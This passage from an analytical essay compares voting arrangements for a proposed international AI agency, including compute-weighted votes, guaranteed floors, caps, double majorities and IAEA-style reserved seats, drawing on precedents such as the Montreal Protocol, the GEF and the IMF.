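The three-part average easily ends the American majority, because no state can get more than a third of all the votes from compute. But compared with the equal floor, which reduces the American share just as much, it gives China about twice as many votes, India about 18 times as many, and Barbados half as many.

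A population term is also a weak defence against the two leading states acting together. If part of the vote followed population and the rest followed compute, the United States would fall below half of the vote when the population part reached about 35%, almost the same as if that part were divided equally among states. The United States and China together would fall below half only at about 60%, compared with 45% under equal division, because China has a larger share of the world's people than of its compute. If Barbados feared a deal between the United States and China, it should prefer equal votes, while India would still do better with population.

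The choice of capacity measure also affects incentives. Schwartzberg counts only contributions that a state has paid, so members have a reason to pay their dues. Counting compute would instead reward them for building data centres.

Formulas that combine population with other measures have a mixed record. The UN uses membership, population and contributions to set targets for how many staff to hire from each country. But when some IMF executive directors suggested basing votes on an average of quotas, population and basic votes, the idea did not win broad support, according to the 2003 staff paper. Guerreschi's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes an assembly to write an AI treaty, with votes initially weighted by population and GDP. Guerreschi is a campaigner, and no government appears to have adopted the proposal.

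### Guarantees for a group and caps on the largest member

A treaty could guarantee votes to a group of states instead of to each one. Lichtenstein notes that the charter of the Inter-American Development Bank reserves 50.005% of the shares for developing countries in the region. The African Development Bank limits non-African members to 40%. The IMF used a looser version in 1976, when it doubled the quota shares of the major oil exporters and stipulated that the collective share of developing countries would not fall.

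Governments still ask for guaranteed minimum shares and similar protections. In September 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of BRICS said that any new IMF quota formula should protect the shares of the poorest members, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs* (2026). The G-24 also wants protection for small members, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026). These demands concern a lender, not an AI agency, but they suggest that many developing countries would bargain over a guaranteed minimum share within a weighted system rather than insist on equal votes everywhere.

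A treaty could also cap the largest member's share, as some commodity agreements have done. Under the International Cocoa Agreement of 2010, exporters as a group have 1,000 votes, importers as a group have another 1,000, and no country may hold more than 400. The effect of a cap depends on who receives the votes above it. The table compares four ways to reduce the United States' share from 75% to 49%.

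| Method | United States | China | Other 191 states together | A state with no compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal floor of 35% | 49% | 9.9% | 41.1% | 0.18% |
| Guarantee of 41.2% for the other 191 as a group | 49% | 9.8% | 41.2% | Depends on how the group divides it |
| Cap, with the surplus divided equally | 49% | 15.1% | 35.9% | 0.14% |
| Cap, with the surplus divided by compute | 49% | 30.6% | 20.4% | 0% |

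Dividing the surplus by compute would hurt most states. China would have more votes than all 191 smaller members combined, which is the condition for a duopoly, and Barbados would still have no votes. A cap therefore helps states without frontier AI only if the treaty also directs the surplus to them.

The big advantage of a group guarantee over an equal floor is that it still holds if capacity becomes even more concentrated. Suppose an agency adopted a 45% equal floor, enough to keep the two leading states at half the votes, and the American share of compute then rose to 90% while China's fell to 5%. The two states would together hold about 53% of the votes. Under a group guarantee, their combined share could not exceed the agreed limit, however much compute they built.

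The disadvantage is that members must decide who belongs to the group and how to divide its votes. If the 191 states divided half of all the votes in proportion to their compute, a country with 1% of the world's compute would get 5% of the votes, and Barbados would get none. Gulf states with large data centres might then speak for "states without frontier AI". Dividing the group's votes equally, or half equally and half by population, would avoid this. The treaty would also need a rule for when a member of the group trains its own frontier model.

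### Small votes count only when states cast them together

A floor slightly above 34% would end the American majority but change very little in practice. With a 35% floor, the United States would have 48.9% of the votes and a state with no compute 0.18%. The United States could pass a proposal with the support of any six such states. Passing a proposal against American opposition would require the votes of China and all the other states except at most five of the smallest.

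The United States could win six votes without much difficulty by offering a few small governments cheap access to its models, or by threatening to withdraw access. Schwartzberg describes powerful states using bribes and threats to win votes in the General Assembly, and thinks weighted voting would reduce this by making small states' votes less valuable. But if one member of an agency were just short of a majority, the last few votes it needed could be very valuable.

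A larger floor makes such deals harder. At 50%, the United States would have 37.8% of the votes and would need the support of 48 states with no compute to form a majority. But it would still win almost every time if the other members voted independently.

Small states could agree on common positions before each meeting, as developing countries often do at the UN. Their shared interest is probably strongest on safety, since none of them wants to suffer a disaster caused by someone else's model. It is weaker on licensing and trade, where Pakistan might want to train its own models and another state might want to keep an American data centre.

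Blocking a harmful decision is easier than winning a vote because it takes fewer states. The difference depends on the decision threshold, so the same guaranteed minimum share can be almost useless under one voting rule and quite valuable under another.

### Will the leading states accept a large floor?

If the guaranteed minimum share were large enough, the United States would lose its blocking share and might then demand a formal veto or refuse to join. MIRI's researchers expect powerful states to join their proposed agreement only if it serves those states' security and economic interests.

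The United States has tried to link votes to money. Shortly before the 1944 Dumbarton Oaks conference, which drafted the plan for the UN, it wanted votes on the UN budget to be proportional to contributions, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Window of Opportunity to Overhaul the U.N. Scale of Assessments*. It joined the UN even though the General Assembly gave members equal votes, but it also had a veto in the Security Council. When the IMF tripled basic votes, the United States gave up part of the quota increase it was eligible for, but kept enough to preserve its share of the votes. These cases suggest that the United States can accept equal votes or a higher guaranteed minimum when it keeps a way to block what it most dislikes.

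The question is therefore whether a floor can give other states real protection without taking away the American veto. The table assumes that the 118 countries outside all seven AI initiatives in the UN's 2024 count have no compute. It shows the floor at which they could block a decision by voting together, and the floors at which the United States could no longer pass a decision alone or block one alone.

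| Votes needed to pass | United States can't pass alone above | The 118 states can block above | United States can't block alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 34% | 82% | 34% |
| Two-thirds | 11% | 55% | 56% |
| 75% | Any floor | 41% | 67% |
| 85% | No floor needed | 25% | 81% |

Under a simple majority, no floor gives both sides a veto. Under a two-thirds rule, the range of floors that do is so narrow that it disappears if the United States has 72% of the compute instead of 75%. With an 85% threshold, any floor between about 25% and 81% gives both sides a veto. With a floor near 25%, all 118 states would have to vote together to block a decision, but with a floor of 35% any 83 of them could block it, and with 50% any 58 could.

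An 85% threshold and a floor of 35% to 50% would thus protect small states much better than a simple majority with the same floor, and would probably be easier for the United States to accept. China would object, because it would have only about 10% of the votes at a 35% floor and could not block anything alone. It might accept if it trusted enough other states to vote with it, but it could reasonably ask for the same protection the United States has.

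A large guaranteed minimum share would also make deadlock more likely, which would hurt states that bear the risks of AI without having frontier AI as much as anyone. MIRI's draft contains a partial remedy, which lets the director-general change training limits immediately when inaction would pose a security risk. With a similar power, an agency with a large minimum share could respond to an emergency before its members had finished bargaining, though they would then care a great deal about who appointed the director-general.

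## Can separate majorities or reserved seats answer the objection better?

Separate majorities would answer half of the objection well. They would stop the United States from imposing rules on everyone else, and they would do so without the very large floor that a single count of votes requires. But they would not let other states impose a limit on American companies. Reserved seats could, because they can be arranged so that no state has a veto, though most states would then have no seat in most years.

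### Two counts instead of one

Under a double majority, a proposal must win two separate counts. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, has used this rule since governments restructured it in 1994. It began as a World Bank pilot programme, and the restructuring replaced the Bank's system of voting by capital, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025).

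The Council of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) has 32 members, 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Under the GEF's founding instrument, reprinted in *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), they first try to reach consensus. If that fails, any member can demand a formal vote, and the proposal then needs support from 60% of the participating states and from states that together have given 60% of all contributions. Donors with just over 40% of the money can therefore block a decision, and so can just over 40% of the states, however poor they are.

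Each Council member represents a country or a group of countries, and one who represents a group may cast each country's votes separately. A small state therefore keeps its own vote even if the rest of its group disagrees with it. At the IMF, by contrast, an executive director who represents several countries must cast all their votes the same way.

In practice the Council makes all its decisions by consensus, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)*. The double majority probably still matters, because each side knows that the other could defeat a proposal in a formal vote.

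For *Governance of the GEF*, Pérez del Castillo (2009) interviewed 31 of the 32 Council members and compared the GEF with other international organisations. The GEF did relatively well on representation and transparency, and to some extent on effectiveness. The evaluation also cites Leonardo Martinez-Diaz's finding that boards with weighted votes give large shareholders control over their money but work less well as democratic forums. These findings are encouraging for double majorities, but if the GEF Council can't agree, a project goes without a grant, whereas deadlock in an AI agency could leave a dangerous training run legal.

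#### The treaty that dropped votes by consumption

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a closer precedent because it restricts something dangerous. Its original voting rule resembled votes by compute. To tighten a limit, the parties needed a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of their combined consumption of the chemicals. The biggest users could therefore block stricter limits on themselves.

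The parties agreed to drop this rule in June 1990, less than three years after they adopted the treaty. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* deletes the words about consumption and requires separate majorities of two groups. The first group is the Article 5 parties, which are developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person, and the second is all other parties. The amendment still requires a two-thirds majority of all the parties.

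China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The same amendment created a fund to pay developing countries' costs, which probably attracted them more than the voting rule did.

The United States ratified the amendment too, although it gave up any chance of a veto based on its consumption. If the other developed countries outvoted it, a stricter limit would still bind it. This is some evidence that the United States can accept binding limits without an individual veto. But American companies were developing substitutes for the chemicals, whereas nobody has a substitute for frontier AI.

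The parties have also acted fairly quickly. The 1990 amendment would have ended developed countries' use of one group of chemicals by 2000. A later version of the treaty, in PacLII's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), moves the date up to 1996. Separate majorities evidently did not prevent the earlier date, though the parties may not have needed a formal vote.

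#### Equal seats in the Multilateral Fund

A 14-member Executive Committee runs the protocol's Multilateral Fund. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee*, each of the two groups chooses seven members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group.

When all members vote, a proposal needs ten votes in total and at least four from each group. The equal division of seats limits the donors more than the separate majorities do. Even without the separate majorities, the seven donors would need three developing countries to reach ten votes, and the separate majorities raise this to four. The arrangement is meant to keep either donors or recipients from dominating the fund, according to UNEP's *Executive Committee*.

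Developing countries also have leverage that does not depend on votes. If a developing country can't meet its obligations because it lacks money or technology, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties then can't start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and considered the problem. An AI agency could similarly suspend some of Bangladesh's inspection duties if rich members failed to pay for the inspectors they had promised.

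#### Proposals for lenders and insurers

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* describes a double majority that the political scientists David Rapkin and Jonathan Strand proposed for the IMF in 2006. A decision would need both a majority of member states and a majority of weighted votes. With 191 members, any 96 could block a proposal, even if they had only a few per cent of the weighted votes. The rule would not by itself end the American veto over major decisions.

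The IMF has not adopted the proposal to use double majorities for ordinary decisions, but it already uses one to amend its founding treaty. Three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, must approve an amendment.

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the World Bank Group's insurer of foreign investments, balances developed and developing countries within a single count of votes. Its 1985 convention gave each member 177 votes plus one for each share it held. The drafters chose 177 so that each group would have about half of the total once all eligible countries had joined.

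These parity votes work like a large guaranteed minimum share. In an AI agency, a 45% floor would similarly balance the United States and China against everyone else. But parity protects other states less than a double majority does. If the two leading states together had half the votes, they could pass a proposal by winning over one small country, whereas under a double majority they would need about half of all members.

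### Reserved seats on the IAEA's Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency gives technologically advanced states seats instead of extra votes. Its Board of Governors has 35 members, each with one vote. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them as the most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their region. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 by region.

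*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to show how this formula arose. An American draft of 1955 proposed 16 seats, ten of them for the main suppliers of nuclear material and technical help. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body in "so tortuous" a way. India's delegate warned that if a few industrialised countries dominated the Board, the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

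Twelve countries, including India, then negotiated a compromise with 23 seats, ten of them elected. It reserved a seat for the most advanced state in each of eight regions. India, one of the strongest critics of domination by advanced states, received the seat for South Asia and still had a designated seat in 1973.

The original formula also reserved two seats for producers of raw nuclear material. Belgium, which was eligible for one, argued that producers had a right to representation because the agency could not exist without them. Much of Belgium's uranium came from its colony in the Congo. DR Congo could make the same argument about cobalt today, although the IAEA's members abolished the producers' seats in 1973.

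#### From 23 seats to 35

| Year | Designated | Elected | Total | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | Original Board |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | Three elected seats for Africa and the Middle East |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | Africa becomes a separate region |
| 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | A seat for China |
| 1999 amendment, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | More seats of both kinds |

According to South Africa's delegate, the negotiators had informally agreed that Africa and the Middle East would get two elected seats on the Board, but in 1957 the General Conference elected only Egypt from the region. In 1961 the members voted to expand the Board for the first time and guarantee the region three seats, but at the same meeting they again failed to elect an African country. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members called second-class membership.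 States without frontier AI should therefore make sure any guarantee of seats is written into the treaty.

By 1984 members had argued for seven years about adding a few elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, but the Board agreed unanimously and without discussion to add a designated seat for China.

The 1999 amendment was supposed to settle the argument, but two-thirds of the members must accept it before it takes effect. By 2025, only 68 of the required 120 had done so. Mayhew calculates that fewer than two states a year have accepted it. At that rate, the amendment would take at least another 26 years, even if no more countries joined the agency. The number required has risen from 96 in 2007 because membership has grown.

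The amendment would help developing countries less than its size suggests. It would add five designated seats but only three elected ones, so the elected share of the Board would fall from 63% to 58%.

It also requires a list that assigns every member state to a region, which 90% of those voting in the General Conference must confirm. No such list exists, partly because Arab states have objected to placing Israel in the Middle East group. Twelve states still belong to no region and so can't stand for election. Kazakhstan tried for about 30 years to join a group before the Far East group admitted it in 2025.

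#### What developing countries still contest

One complaint is that some regions have too few seats on the IAEA's Board. In 1977 Africa had 23% of the agency's members but 15% of the Board's seats. Pakistan calculated that a state in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia waited more than nine years between terms on average, compared with less than six elsewhere. The Board has also grown more slowly than the membership. It included 38% of members in 1957 and includes about 19% today.

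Critics also complain that designated members effectively choose themselves. Iran has objected since 2015 to the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. The United Kingdom and the United States have defended the current arrangement. Some critics want a completely new structure, while many of the states without a region would prefer to bring the 1999 amendment into force.

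Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency have never agreed on how to measure which states deserve a seat on its board. In the 1980s Spain proposed designating the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, using figures verified by the agency. A working group in 1988 compared six possible bases for dividing seats, including population, nuclear power and financial contributions, and wrote of the "futility" of relying on any single one. Experts in the 1990s largely agreed on a list of criteria but not on how to weight them. Members of an AI agency would have the same argument about chips, models and researchers, and the ranking of states would change much faster.

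#### Would it work for AI?

An IAEA-style board would give the United States much less control than a compute formula would. The United States would have a secure seat, but only one of 35 votes and no veto.

Rotating seats would help Barbados less than it might hope. If 180 states took equal turns in 22 elected seats, with two-year terms, each would serve about once every 16 years. The agency could make its most important decisions about frontier AI between two of Barbados's terms. The GEF's system of groups would partly solve this, because a board member could cast Barbados's vote even when Barbados had no seat. Okolo and Raji suggest rotating leadership positions and regional working groups with real decision-making power. A rotating chair would give small states some control over the agenda, but it would not help much if they lost every vote.

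The United States could accept a single vote at the IAEA partly because comprehensive inspections are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency's rules would fall mainly on American companies, so Washington would probably ask for more protection. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers model their executive council on the IAEA's Board of Governors and leave open which countries would join it, but they expect the United States and China to have far more influence than other countries over restrictions on AI.

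### One proposal under seven rules

Suppose an AI agency limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and a member proposes cutting the limit to 10²⁵. All 193 UN members belong to the agency and vote. The United States has 75% of the compute and China has 15%. The table shows who could pass or block the cut.

| Rule | Who can pass the cut | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by compute, simple majority | The United States alone | The United States alone |
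| 35% floor, simple majority | The United States and any six other states | The United States and any six others, or nearly all other states together |
| 35% floor, 85% of votes needed | The United States and others with about 36% of the votes | The United States alone, China and any 28 others, or any 83 small states |
| Over half of members and over half of compute | The United States and any 96 others | The United States alone, or any 97 states |
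| 60% of members and 60% of compute, as in the GEF | The United States and any 115 others | The United States alone, or any 78 states |
| Two-thirds of members, with majorities of frontier states and of other states | The United States, China and any 127 others | The United States alone, China alone, or any 65 others |
| Board of 35 with equal votes, two-thirds needed | Any 24 board members | Any 12 board members |

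The frontier group in the sixth row consists of the United States and China. A majority of the group requires both countries, so each has a veto.

Whether a double majority helps Pakistan depends on who wants the cut. American companies might welcome the cut because it would hold back newcomers. If votes were weighted by compute alone, the United States could impose it. Under either double majority that counts compute, Pakistan could block the cut with enough support from other states.

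If 192 states wanted the cut for safety reasons and the United States opposed it, the cut would pass only on a board with equal votes, or under the 35% floor with a simple majority if almost every other state supported it. It would fail under all the other rules based on compute, and under separate majorities with a frontier group of two. A double majority would leave Pakistan exposed to whatever American companies did under the old limit.

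The double majorities based on compute would also do little for China, which would have no veto unless a proposal needed the support of states with more than 85% of the compute. China would therefore probably insist on a separate frontier group.

Counting members equally also brings back the problem of very small states, since the 97 smallest could block a cut that everyone else wanted. The Council of the European Union avoids this by requiring, for most decisions, the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. An AI agency could count population as well as members and compute, but a third count would create another way to block a decision.

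#### Cuts that happen unless somebody stops them

The treaty could schedule cuts in advance and require a double majority to cancel them. The double-majority rule lets the United States block a new cut, but it could not cancel a scheduled one alone. If the limit were due to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ on a fixed date, the United States would need the votes of 96 other states to keep it at 10²⁶.

The Montreal Protocol works in a similar way. The 1990 amendment required developed countries to reduce one group of chemicals to 80% of the 1989 level in 1993, 15% in 1997 and zero in 2000. Developing countries could delay compliance by ten years. The parties could vote to change the schedule, but if they deadlocked, the cuts stayed in place.

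The United States would have to accept the schedule when it joined, which might be the hardest part of the negotiation. But the schedule could start slowly, and the United States would know what it was agreeing to. States without frontier AI could gain more from a strict schedule, even with an American veto over anything stricter, than from equal votes in an agency that began with no limits.

### Who would draw the line between the groups?

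Separate majorities for frontier states and all other states require a test for which states belong in each group. That test would determine which group India, France and South Korea join, and therefore how much protection the United States and China have.

| Test | India | France | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing-country status, as under the Montreal Protocol | Developing group, with China | Other group, with the United States | Developing group |
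| Home to a developer that has trained a model above a set size | Depends on the size chosen | Depends on the size chosen | Depends on the size chosen |
| Most advanced in its region, as at the IAEA | Likely reserved seat for South Asia | Competes with the United Kingdom and Germany | Competes with China and Japan |

The ozone treaty's division of countries would be a poor fit for AI. It would put China, which has the second-largest share of compute, and South Korea, which makes much of the world's AI memory, in the same group as Barbados. Finland, which has no notable frontier developer, would be in the same group as the United States.

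A test based on training compute would be more relevant. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) suggests limiting binding rules to systems trained with about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that also show capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. The agency could define a frontier state as one where a developer has trained such a system.

The number of states that pass the test would affect which of them could block a proposal. If only the United States and China pass, each has a veto. If France and South Korea also pass, a majority is three out of four, so the other three could outvote the United States, but the United States and China together could still block a proposal. If India passes as well, a majority is three out of five, so India, France and South Korea could together outvote the United States and China.

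The United States and China would therefore want a strict test. France would want one it could pass, because it would have far more influence as one of four frontier states than as one of about 190 others. It might subsidise a very large training run mainly to change groups, a perverse result for a safety agency. If the frontier group instead weighted its votes by compute, the United States would decide for the whole group.

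The treaty should at least use a published test that automatically places every state in a group. The Montreal Protocol's per-person consumption limit was fairly easy to apply because parties reported their consumption. The IAEA lets its regional groups decide which states to admit, which is how Kazakhstan could spend decades outside all of them.

Any fixed number for AI would also need regular revision, since developers can train equally capable models with less compute as their methods improve. Stauffacher would assign the revisions to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel would probably be more neutral than governments. But if its decisions determined which voting group each country belonged to as well as which systems the rules covered, governments would have a stronger reason to pressure the scientists.

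### Different rules for different decisions

An agency can use different voting rules for different decisions. The Montreal Protocol lets the parties tighten existing limits by separate majorities, and the result binds all parties, including those that voted against it. To control a new chemical, they have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

An AI agency could divide its decisions in a similar way:

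| Decision | Possible rule | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting members and dividing money for access to AI | One state, one vote | Small and poor states |
| Changing an existing limit on training | Majorities of members and of compute | Leading states, and large coalitions of others |
| Creating a new kind of duty | Consent of each state that it would bind | Every state |
| Pausing a suspicious training run | Majority of a small committee, for a limited time | States exposed to the danger |

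Equal votes make the most sense for decisions about benefits, because a state's compute doesn't show how much help it needs. But these votes should cover only money or services that members have already promised. Otherwise a majority could order an American company to hand over a model that the company considered too dangerous to share, so the United States would probably refuse to join.

Requiring a state's consent for new duties has the opposite weakness, because a state could refuse an inspection rule and continue training models in secret. The Montreal Protocol discourages refusal by banning its members from trading the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty. The ban can also apply to a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical. An AI agency could similarly restrict chip exports to states that rejected inspections. But this would put pressure on countries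 that depended on imported chips, so their consent would not be entirely free.

Governments would also argue about which rule applied. A ban on selling advanced chips to Pakistan could be classed as a technical limit or as a decision about access. If the United States could choose the category, it could pick the rule most likely to let it win. The treaty would need to list in detail which decisions fall under each rule, and perhaps create a court to settle disputes.

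Stauffacher would reduce these disputes by giving an agency less to decide. Binding rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and incident reports, and would keep full control of everything else, including data policy and industrial strategy. This would fit India's demand to develop AI according to its own goals.

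The same proposal makes access part of the bargain. Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject binding rules if the states that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder". The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to peaceful technology in return for restrictions, but many developing countries think the nuclear powers did not provide enough of it. A vote on how to spend an access fund would give them some control over how that access is delivered, though the vote would be worth little if the fund had no money.

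### Every veto slows the agency down

Separate majorities make it harder to pass anything. In the twelve-member agency used earlier, half of all voting patterns pass a proposal when votes are allocated by compute. Requiring a majority of members as well reduces this to 25%, exactly as if members had equal votes and A had a veto. Raising both requirements to 60%, as in the GEF, reduces it to 14%. If A and B must both agree, along with two-thirds of all members, only 9% of patterns pass. Each additional veto also lets someone else demand a concession.

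The timetable could be as serious a problem as the votes. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it, and an adopted adjustment normally takes effect six months after they are notified of the decision. A change therefore takes about a year even when everybody agrees. The GEF's Council meets only twice a year. The world's supply of AI compute could more than double in the time an agency with similar procedures took to lower a limit.

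A small committee could act in the meantime. Like the Multilateral Fund's committee, it might be split equally between two groups, in this case frontier states and other states. It might have the power to pause a training run for 30 days by simple majority. If the alarm were false, the developer would lose a month. To prevent harassment of developers, the treaty could forbid a second pause of the same run without new evidence.

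The hardest question is whether the pause should end or continue by default after day 30. If it ends unless a double majority extends it, the United States could let an American company resume a run that most of the world considered dangerous. If it continues until a double majority lifts it, 97 states could stop the run indefinitely, which the United States might never accept. An independent technical body could instead decide whether the developer had dealt with the specific danger, so neither side could win simply by refusing to agree.
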